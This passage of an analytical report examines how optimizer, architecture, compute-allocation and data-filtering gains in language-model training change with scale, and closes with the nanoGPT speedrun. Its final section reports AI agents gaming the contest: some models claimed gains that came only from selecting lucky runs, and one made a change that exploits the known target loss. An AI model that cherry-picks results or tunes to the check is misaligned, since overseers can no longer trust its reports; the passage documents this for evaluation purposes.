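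Copying settings from one optimizer to another can make the measured gain too large or too small. The best weight decay for Lion, one of the ten alternatives, was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Copying AdamW's settings to Muon should, if anything, understate Muon's gain, so it can't explain why Moonshot's multiplier was higher than everyone else's. Batch size is a more likely reason. Moonshot used 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens per batch, while Qiu and colleagues used 0.12 million and expected larger batches to increase the gain from matrix-based optimizers.

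The reported multiplier also depends on how much tuning an experimenter does. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) calculated the expected penalty for picking a setting at random from a fixed list of candidates instead of using the best one. The penalty was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With little tuning, this difference alone could erase Muon's advantage.

### Separate curves or a shared one

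Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, asked whether the data can support a separate scaling law for each optimizer. They trained more than 250 models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Refitting with one run left out could change the coefficients greatly but barely change the fitted losses. Their separate fits gave AdamW an irreducible loss of 2.11 and Muon 1.90. Extrapolating these curves far enough makes Muon's advantage unlimited, whereas the separate fits by Wen and colleagues had AdamW overtaking Muon.

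As an alternative, Volkova and colleagues fitted one law to AdamW and allowed each other optimizer only two adjustments:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If ρ_D is 2, one token has the same effect with the optimizer as two have with AdamW. If developers split compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the efficiency multiplier is ρ_N × ρ_D at every scale, so this law assumes a constant gain. Fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, it predicted losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits. This favours a constant multiplier within that range, but 1.5 billion is a short extrapolation, where a simpler formula often predicts better even when it is slightly wrong.

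Muon's multiplier under this law was 2.0 for one combination of architecture and dataset and 1.4 for another. The same researchers obtained both Moonshot's figure and that of Qiu and colleagues using the same procedure, so some of the disagreement between studies may reflect real differences between the models they trained.

All these multipliers leave out the optimizer's own computation. Liu and colleagues put it at 1–3% of the time taken by the forward and backward passes, but the share depends on the software. When Volkova and colleagues replaced tokens with measured training time, Muon's factor of 2.08 for data fell to 1.01 for time, although its factor for model size rose to 1.22. In the language-model tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon beat AdamW at equal data but lost at equal time, because the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time.

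### Larger models

Experiments published in 2026 extend the comparison well beyond 1.2 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5×10^22 FLOP. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 and 8 billion, respectively). When both optimizers used batches of 25 million tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model reached a lower training loss with Muon than with AdamW, and its average scores were slightly higher in every group of benchmarks. Muon also worked well with batches two or three times as large, where AdamW deteriorated. The researchers did not calculate an efficiency multiplier, and they transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of the updates, so their results are better evidence that Muon helps than of how much it helps.

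Batch size matters especially at frontier scale because large batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. A small experiment that gives each optimizer its best batch size cannot measure this advantage.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of about 10% for Muon with weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix instead of using weight decay, achieved 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. With an exponent of 0.095 and an excess loss of 1, that would be a multiplier of about 1.5. But the researchers chose both optimizers' hyperparameters by hand, so unequal tuning could explain some of the difference.

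Developers have also adopted Muon for much larger models. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as trained with Muon.

### Extending the decline to 120 billion parameters

Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 had only the decline reported by Wen and colleagues, from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A power law through these two points has an exponent of

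ln(1.1/1.4) / ln(12) = −0.097

Increasing the model size another hundredfold, to 120 billion parameters, multiplies the speedup by 100^(−0.097), or 0.64. The forecast speedup is 1.1 × 0.64 = 0.70, so Muon would need over 40% more compute than AdamW. The forecast falls below 1 at 3.2 billion parameters.

The forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses. The forecaster could instead assume that the gain above 1 follows a power law, falling from 0.4 to 0.1. This curve passes through the same two points but approaches 1 without going below it.

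| Assumption | 0.1 billion parameters | 1.2 billion | 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The multiplier follows a power law | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| The gain above 1 follows a power law | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| The multiplier is constant, as Qiu and colleagues found | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Small errors in the measurements matter almost as much. If the true multipliers were 1.3 and 1.2 instead of 1.4 and 1.1, the first method would give 1.03 instead of 0.70. If compute grows with the square of model size, the decline from 1.4 to 1.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.004 between the two scaling exponents. Random variation between runs caused an error nearly as large, 0.0035, in the four-run example in the previous section.

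NVIDIA's results are direct evidence against the first row. Restated in terms of compute, that power law predicts a multiplier of about 0.9 at 5×10^22 FLOP, but Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at that scale. Adoption by developers is indirect evidence against it, because a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run has a strong reason to avoid an optimizer that would waste a third of the compute. Zhipu's repeated use is more informative than a first trial because the company had already seen how a large model trained with Muon turned out.

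Adoption does not show how large the multiplier is, though. None of these developers has published a matching AdamW run at the same scale, and they may have chosen Muon partly because of small experiments like those above. They also had reasons unrelated to FLOP, since Muon saves memory by storing one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, and it tolerates larger batches. A developer could sensibly adopt it whether the multiplier was 1.05 or 1.8. Its use in trillion-parameter models therefore makes a multiplier well below 1 unlikely, but rules out almost no value above 1.

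## Architectures, compute allocation and data: gains that depend on scale

Muon's trend is small enough that careful studies disagree about its direction. Changes to a model's architecture, or to how developers divide compute between parameters and text, can have much steeper trends. Gundlach and colleagues studied several such changes together to explain why the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss fell so far between 2012 and 2023. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated that it fell by a factor of 22,000.

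### Modest gains from individual components

They started with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is high, and a Transformer reaches it with about 10^15 FLOP, but it was the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Efficiency multiplier |
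|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such gains change with scale by training a "retro" Transformer, with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, at many sizes alongside the modern one. At a loss of 5.3, the modern version's efficiency multiplier was 1.33, less than the product of the separate gains. They classed the changes as scale-invariant because the two versions had similar scaling exponents, 0.093 for the modern one and 0.089 for the retro one.

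But even that gap matters over a long extrapolation. Taken at face value, it would double the multiplier from 1.33 to about 2.7 between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, using 40 tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a formula to set the rate for the main runs. They then fitted power laws to the best results above 10^16 FLOP, with an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both architectures.

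The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, against the Transformer's 0.093. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The formula for the trend connects the two figures:

s = 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28

An LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3. The multiplier should therefore grow by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29, and it does. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 77 when extended to the compute budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

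Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already used the translation results in the original Transformer paper to estimate the Transformer's compute advantage at 20 to 50 times. In those results, a small Transformer trained with 3.3×10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an earlier system trained with 7.7×10^19, or 23 times as much. A larger Transformer roughly matched a group of convolutional networks that had used 52 times as much compute. These ratios agree only loosely with 77, because translation is a different task and convolutional networks are not LSTMs. But they come from finished models trained with roughly 10 to 100 times the compute of the largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues, and they are clearly larger than 7.9.

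### Dividing compute between parameters and text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, a rule named Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the parameters that represent individual tokens), and a fixed-length warmup period at the start of training.

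Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error without training anything. They assumed that Hoffmann's fitted law for N parameters and D tokens is correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a budget C, Kaplan's rule gives N and D, and the law gives the resulting loss. Dividing C by the compute that the best split would need to reach the same loss gives the multiplier. Their formulas give these values:

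| Budget in FLOP | Kaplan's split | Chinchilla's split | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.65 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 1.3×10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
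| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3 |

(These constants favour more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.)

Near 10^19 FLOP the two rules almost coincide, because Kaplan fitted his rule to small runs and it works there. An experimenter comparing the rules at that budget would have found no gain. Testing at two budgets would still have led to an underestimate at larger scales, because the gain grows faster than a power law. Extrapolating the growth between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP as a power law gives a multiplier of about 2.1 at 10^23 FLOP, whereas the full formula gives 7.3.

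The calculation measures how much extra compute developers would have used by following Kaplan's advice fully, but they followed it only in part. Kaplan's rule would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and training it would have used 11 times the necessary compute. OpenAI actually used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which by the same law took about 3 times the necessary compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most developers followed, so the historical gain from Chinchilla's split may be smaller than their figure.

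### The total for 2023

At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer with Kaplan's split gives an extrapolated multiplier of 352. Chinchilla's split contributes another factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from later refinements to the Transformer and from mixture-of-experts models, which they count as a constant factor of 2. The product is 3,360, allowing for rounding. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only about 20. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total at the 2023 budget.

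These numbers come from the paper's current version. Later commentary quotes different totals from the November 2025 version. Forethought, for example, cites a 21,400-fold gain by 2025, or 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The ICML 2026 abstract puts the total for 2023 at 6,930, about twice the current figure. Such a large change between the same group's revisions suggests that the estimate is imprecise.

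### The same models, growing at 63% a year or not at all

When a multiplier depends on compute, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The multiplier grows by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but it stays at 2, showing no progress, if the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

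The 63% comes from growth in compute. The training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM widens as budgets grow. If budgets had stopped growing, the 63% would have dropped to zero without any change in what researchers knew.

A growth rate measured against LSTMs doesn't show how much less compute next year's method will need than this year's for the same result. Adding that rate to the expected growth in compute would also count some of the benefit of larger budgets as new research. To estimate effective compute, a forecaster has to use the same baseline throughout and let the multiplier vary with the budget.

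### Mixture-of-experts models

The 0% in that comparison depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant. In an ordinary, or *dense*, Transformer, every token passes through all the layers' parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store much more than a dense model that uses the same FLOP per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, which are difficult to build at small scale, and instead took their factor of 2 from earlier comparisons.

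In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that the gain from mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, and that dense models would perform better above about a trillion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) attributed this conclusion to the study's design. Clark's team fitted their scaling law to models that were all trained on 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger ones. The shortage hurt mixture-of-experts models more because they need longer training before they overtake dense ones.

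Krajewski and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of training text. They did more than 100 runs on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, and estimated a multiplier of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, rising above 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. Their largest runs used about five orders of magnitude less compute than 10^25 FLOP.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gains that also grow with compute. The team trained over 300 models, mostly with 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, and set the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget. In their fitted formula, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the multiplier about 1.6-fold. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the formula gives a multiplier of just under 3 at 10^18 FLOP, about 4.5 at 10^20 and 7 at 10^22.

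They tested the last of these predictions by training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took about 7 times as much compute, but the final losses differed by only about 0.01. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0. Despite the similar losses, it did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 against 48.0.

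At 10^20 FLOP, the two studies' estimates differ by more than a factor of four. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to Krajewski and colleagues using the same hyperparameters in every experiment, and partly to their sparser design, which used a smaller share of its experts for each token. The trends are much closer, with s about 0.06 in the older study and 0.10 in the newer one. The evidence that the gain grows therefore looks stronger than the evidence for its size. Tian and colleagues' figures are the better starting point because they tuned more carefully and checked their prediction with a large pair of models. Extending their trend to 10^27 FLOP gives a multiplier of about 22.

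There are reasons to expect a smaller gain. For one typical design, the fits by Tian and colleagues imply that the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^22 FLOP needs 1.8 times as much text as the best dense model, and that this ratio rises with compute. A developer who runs short of text will not get the full gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves its exponents unchanged. The multiplier would then stay roughly constant as compute grows.

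Replacing 2 with 7 in the historical calculation raises the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 12,000, although few developers were using designs this efficient by then. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, a trend of 0.10 also raises the growth rate measured against dense Transformers from zero to about 15% a year.

### Methods that look harmful in small models

A developer could reject a scale-dependent method before reaching the scale at which it helps. Sanderson and colleagues call a method *compute-dependent* if it has little or no benefit at low compute but a large benefit at higher compute. They tested several methods on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which connects each token to only some of the earlier ones, had a multiplier of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it nearly doubled the compute needed. Its multiplier in the larger model was 0.96. The multiplier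 for multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, rose from 0.67 to 0.93.

Both improved with size, but neither reached 1, so the experiment leaves open whether they ever save training compute. (Multi-query attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run after training.)

Over the same range, the gain from a combination of three methods that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-*independent* fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Another such drop would take it below 1, yet developers use all three methods in very large models. The two model sizes are probably too close together to show much about the trend, especially since each run lasted 50,000 steps and full training of the larger model takes about 600,000.

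Josephson, who worked on the same experiments, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest historical gains needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which favours laboratories with many chips. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer organizations can afford runs at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of top-end chips.

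The cases above support both. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's growing advantage in models below 30 million parameters, using eight older chips for three days. The gain from Chinchilla's split would not have been visible at 10^19 FLOP, about 50 times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer run. Whether a small experiment can reveal a gain depends on whether the gain has begun to appear at the sizes the experimenter can afford.

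### Data filtering: a gain that reverses

Developers usually filter web text before training, removing pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the gain from filtering can shrink as compute grows and then become a loss.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept only 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured loss on three cleaner collections. For a model of 15 million parameters, unfiltered text gave higher loss than four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing even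 after 100 billion tokens of training. For models of 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave lower loss than all five.

Filtering improves the quality of the text but leaves less of it. A model with a large compute budget has to train on the filtered set many times, and it learns less from each additional pass. The filtered set therefore has a higher loss floor, in the sense used above for irreducible loss, but this matters only once the model's loss gets near it.

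Low-quality text also harms larger models less. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to the training data, the 15-million-parameter model got worse. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without them, except in the run with the most shuffled documents, which had not caught up when training stopped. Shuffled documents still contain information about which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently learn from it while distinguishing these documents from ordinary text.

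The reversal depends on the amount of text as well as on compute. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a 240-trillion-token collection and compared it with RefinedWeb, a filtered set that keeps 13% of the text. They predict that unfiltered text will outperform the filtered set at around 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times frontier scale in 2026.

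Two versions of the calculation give that figure, but both rely on the same measured crossing points and extrapolate 24,000-fold in the amount of text. The experiments covered only dense Transformers trained without synthetic text. If the prediction is roughly right, filtering still saves compute at today's frontier, though perhaps less than in a small experiment.

This experiment's design is useful beyond filtering. A small model trained on a small part of a huge collection never runs out of good text, so an ordinary small-scale test would have shown a gain but not the reversal. Mohri and colleagues found the reversal by shrinking the supply of text along with the model. Experimenters who expect a resource to be scarce at frontier scale should make it scarce in their small tests too.

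### Objections to the historical account

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their experiments. By the usual approximation, their largest Transformer run used about 2×10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than a budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further, because matching an early Transformer at that budget would take an LSTM about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run. Even the multiplier of 29 appears to rely on an extrapolated LSTM curve, which reaches a loss of 4.4 at about 8×10^17 FLOP.

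They reply that the conclusion holds even if the exponents are far off. When they varied the exponent gap by 25% in either direction, the total changed enormously, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. Outside evidence also supports the direction of the trend. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech. It is reasonable to accept that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale and to treat 352 as a rough guess.

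Weak tuning of the LSTM is a more serious worry because it could produce the trend on its own. If the LSTM's settings were slightly wrong for small models and badly wrong for larger ones, its exponent would look too low, in the same way that poorly scaled weight decay made Muon's advantage disappear. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Apart from the learning rate, most of the LSTM's settings came from a 2017 study, including a limit that let training signals travel back through only 32 tokens.

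Gundlach and colleagues tried two obvious changes to the LSTM. Adding a second layer made it worse at every size, and restoring dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised a small model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They concede that thorough tuning at every size might still improve the LSTM's scaling. On the other hand, they trained both architectures on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may have put the Transformer at a disadvantage, since one of its strengths is using information from much earlier in the text.

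The study also covers few innovations and stops in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure a separate trend for most components. They argue that none can matter much, because reverting four at once barely changed the exponent. That is good evidence about the four together, but one component's gain could have grown with scale while another's shrank, cancelling the effect.

The experiments used one dataset throughout, so the total of 3,360 excludes gains from better training data, which may be the largest omission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may be progress in data quality. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tested this by training models with different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, on ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer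 data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

These results don't show that data contributes as much at frontier scale. The recipes include changes that mainly keep very large runs stable, a benefit that a small test cannot detect. Large models may also gain less from careful data selection, as Dwarkesh Podcast itself notes and as the filtering experiments suggest. If data gains shrink with scale while architectural gains grow, a ranking of the two measured at 10^19 FLOP could reverse at 10^27.

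Gundlach and colleagues also leave gains from training after the main run out of their total. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but don't include it. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably also works better at larger scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce the success. But it knows of no study that measures how this gain changes with compute.

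## The nanoGPT speedrun as a test of transfer

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text reaches 3.28. They must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same text, but may change the architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters and low-level code. A second track starts from a model of 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92. Contestants publish the code for every record, and people have tried some of the improvements on larger models.

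The starting code, based on Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds) by March 2026. METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors over that period, which together made the code 31 times faster. In May 2026 three Yale students brought the time down to 81.2 seconds, an effort one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system built by the company Recursive had lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than the starting code.

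All of this happens at roughly 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of frontier scale in 2026.

### Saved computation and the yearly rate

Hans Gundlach, who led the historical study of LSTMs and Transformers, also analysed the speedrun. He had AI coding agents estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record, and compared the results with the recorded times. Changes that saved time without saving FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, so the 31-fold speedup corresponds to an efficiency multiplier of about 28. The starting code was already fast, which left little to gain from better use of the chips. The agents' estimates are rough, and the gap between time savings and FLOP savings was wider on the 350-million-parameter track.

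A forecaster could take three different annual rates from the same list of records. A multiplier of 28 in 22 months would be about sixfold a year. Gundlach gets a factor of 1.61 a year by spreading the multiplier over 2019 to 2026, because the contest started from a recipe much like the original GPT-2's. This makes sense because many early records used techniques that other researchers had published since GPT-2. From January 2025 to April 2026, when contestants had to rely more on their own ideas, training time fell by 57%, or about a factor of 2 a year.

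Gundlach's rate for 2019 to 2026 implies a 6.8-fold gain over the four years to 2023. His controlled experiments predict only a 2.85-fold gain for those years. He suspects that some speedrun improvements are too specific to the contest or don't work on larger models, but also that his experiments missed some innovations.

### Why one estimate is 707 and another is 75

The researcher Parker Whitfill made a parallel analysis. METR reports that he and Gundlach agree that FLOP efficiency has improved by 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since 2019, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. But their totals for the whole period differ, at 707 and about 75.

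| Total since 2019 | What it measures | What it includes besides FLOP savings |
|---|---|---|
| 707 (Whitfill) | Training time on fixed hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code |
| About 75 (Gundlach) | Training cost | A smaller allowance for better use of the chips |
| 600 (Karpathy) | Dollars needed to match GPT-2 | Cheaper chips and better training text |

If we divide out the FLOP savings, Whitfill's total leaves a factor of roughly 20 for running the chips faster, while Gundlach's leaves 2 or 3. Gundlach inferred his factor from prices. Training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves 2.1 to 2.5. His hardware factor compares the chips' advertised peak speeds, which newer chips reach with low-precision arithmetic,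 so he may be counting as hardware progress some of what Whitfill counts as software progress. Gundlach also warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

Karpathy's 600, which Willison (2026) quotes, compares $43,000 in 2019 with $73 in January 2026.

Only the FLOP part of the speedup belongs in a calculation of effective compute. A later note from METR describes the 700-fold figure as a reduction in the compute needed for a GPT-2-level model, but Whitfill's figure measures time. Using 707 as an efficiency multiplier would overstate effective compute about 20-fold.

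### The same improvements at 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters

Contestants on the 350-million-parameter track got most of their speedup by adopting the small track's improvements, almost all in one step. The contest's code repository also has loss curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gundlach found similar gains at all three sizes, slightly larger in the smaller models. None of the improvements clearly became much more beneficial with scale.

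This is good evidence that most of the combined gain remains after a twelvefold increase in parameters, or about a 150-fold increase in compute if the training text grows in proportion. But training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 2.7×10^20 FLOP, and frontier scale is nearly 4 million times that. Suppose the multiplier was 10% lower at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph. If it kept falling as the same power of compute, a multiplier of 28 in the small model would be about 18 at 10^27 FLOP.

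The combined result also conceals what happened to each component. A few improvements could have grown more valuable while others stopped working.

### What carried over, and what probably won't

Muon, which first appeared in the contest's third record, is the clearest success because developers now use it in very large models. However, the contest's results did not establish how much it would save at that scale.

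Two smaller inventions from the speedrun helped in nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model as capable as GPT-2. The smear gate mixes a little of the previous token's representation into the current one, so the network doesn't need to use attention to look one position back. Backout lets the network subtract, just before it makes a prediction, some of what its earlier layers contributed, which may be useful to later layers but not to the prediction itself. Karpathy told an AI agent to look for ideas in the speedrun, and the agent's changes, including these two, cut nanochat's training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent also retuned other settings, so the two inventions account for only part of the reduction.

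Other improvements depend on details of the small run. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some are unlikely to scale. One contributor found that the model trained faster with 64 adjustable connection strengths than with 56 or 72, probably because of how eight chips divide and read them. Contestants have also tuned the learning-rate schedule and the distance over which attention operates to suit a run of about 1,500 steps. There is little reason to expect the same values to work for a run of a million.

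The contest can also reject methods that would help in a longer run. The Yale students tried several optimizers, including AdEMAMix, and found that the slow averages these methods keep need more than 1,500 steps to become useful. AdEMAMix was among the best optimizers in the longer runs by Semenov and colleagues. The students also tried starting with short text sequences and lengthening them during training. The faster steps should have saved about 3 seconds, but the software had to recompile the model each time the length changed, and this took longer than the time saved. A few recompilations would add little to the length of a run lasting weeks.

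### Fitting the recipe to a loss of 3.28

After some 80 records, the recipe's components are closely tuned to one another and to the target. djdumpling calls the result a "tight local optimum" because nearly every replacement the students tried made it worse. Each replacement had to beat a component that others had tuned for months. A method can therefore fail here even though it would beat the ordinary version of that component elsewhere.

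The students set their own record by adding an operation to the recipe. The output of an attention layer includes some information about the current token that the network already has. They subtracted part of this information, with the amount learned during training for each part of the network. Subtracting a fixed amount failed to reach the target loss, but the learned version reached it in 30 fewer steps, about 2% of the run. Removing those steps from the old recipe would have saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss too high. The extra operations added about 1.1 seconds, so the net saving was 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%.

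Random variation matters for gains this small. Removing the 30 steps from the old recipe raised its average loss by 0.0038. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.0014, which is equivalent to about 0.8% of the training steps, slightly more than the improvement. The students had to average ten runs of each version to detect the improvement.

### The failures are missing

The public list of records contains only ideas that worked, so counting the records gives almost no information about the chance that a new idea will succeed. The students pursued a couple of dozen lines of work for one record. Two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on failures, and one went through about 30 ideas in three days to find one that worked.

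Entries that were lucky in testing are also more likely to become records, which tends to inflate the measured gains. The contest requires repeated runs and a statistical test, but the remaining errors can carry over into later official times. To correct for differences between machines, a contestant reruns the previous record on the same machine as the new entry and subtracts the improvement from the official time. In one case the official time was 86.10 seconds, the rerun took 86.74 and the new version took 86.22, so the new official record was 85.58 seconds. Any luck in that 0.52-second improvement stays in the official time until someone retests the whole series.

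Another selection effect is subtler but matters more for extrapolation. Contestants keep whatever works at 124 million parameters, whether or not it works at other sizes, so the records should contain more size-specific tricks than a random sample of training ideas would.

### AI agents as contestants

In 2026 several groups gave the contest to AI agents, which can try far more variations than people. In July METR published runs by six models that started from the 78th record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments. METR then reran their claimed improvements at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared because they had only selected lucky runs. Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%.

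METR compared these gains with those from human work, which it estimated to cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR estimated horizons of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost. At $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons would be $120 and $160, respectively.

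The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. In one of the rejected changes, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That works only if the developer knows the final loss in advance and doesn't need to train the model further. The maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

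On a separate track, contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two agents had made about 10,000 runs and that the better one needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents relied on combining and tuning known methods. When the company required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

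People soon lowered the record further. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, while the latest human entry took 2,600. These are speedups of 1.21 and 1.27 in steps, which leave out the optimizer's own computation. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run and is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests scale.

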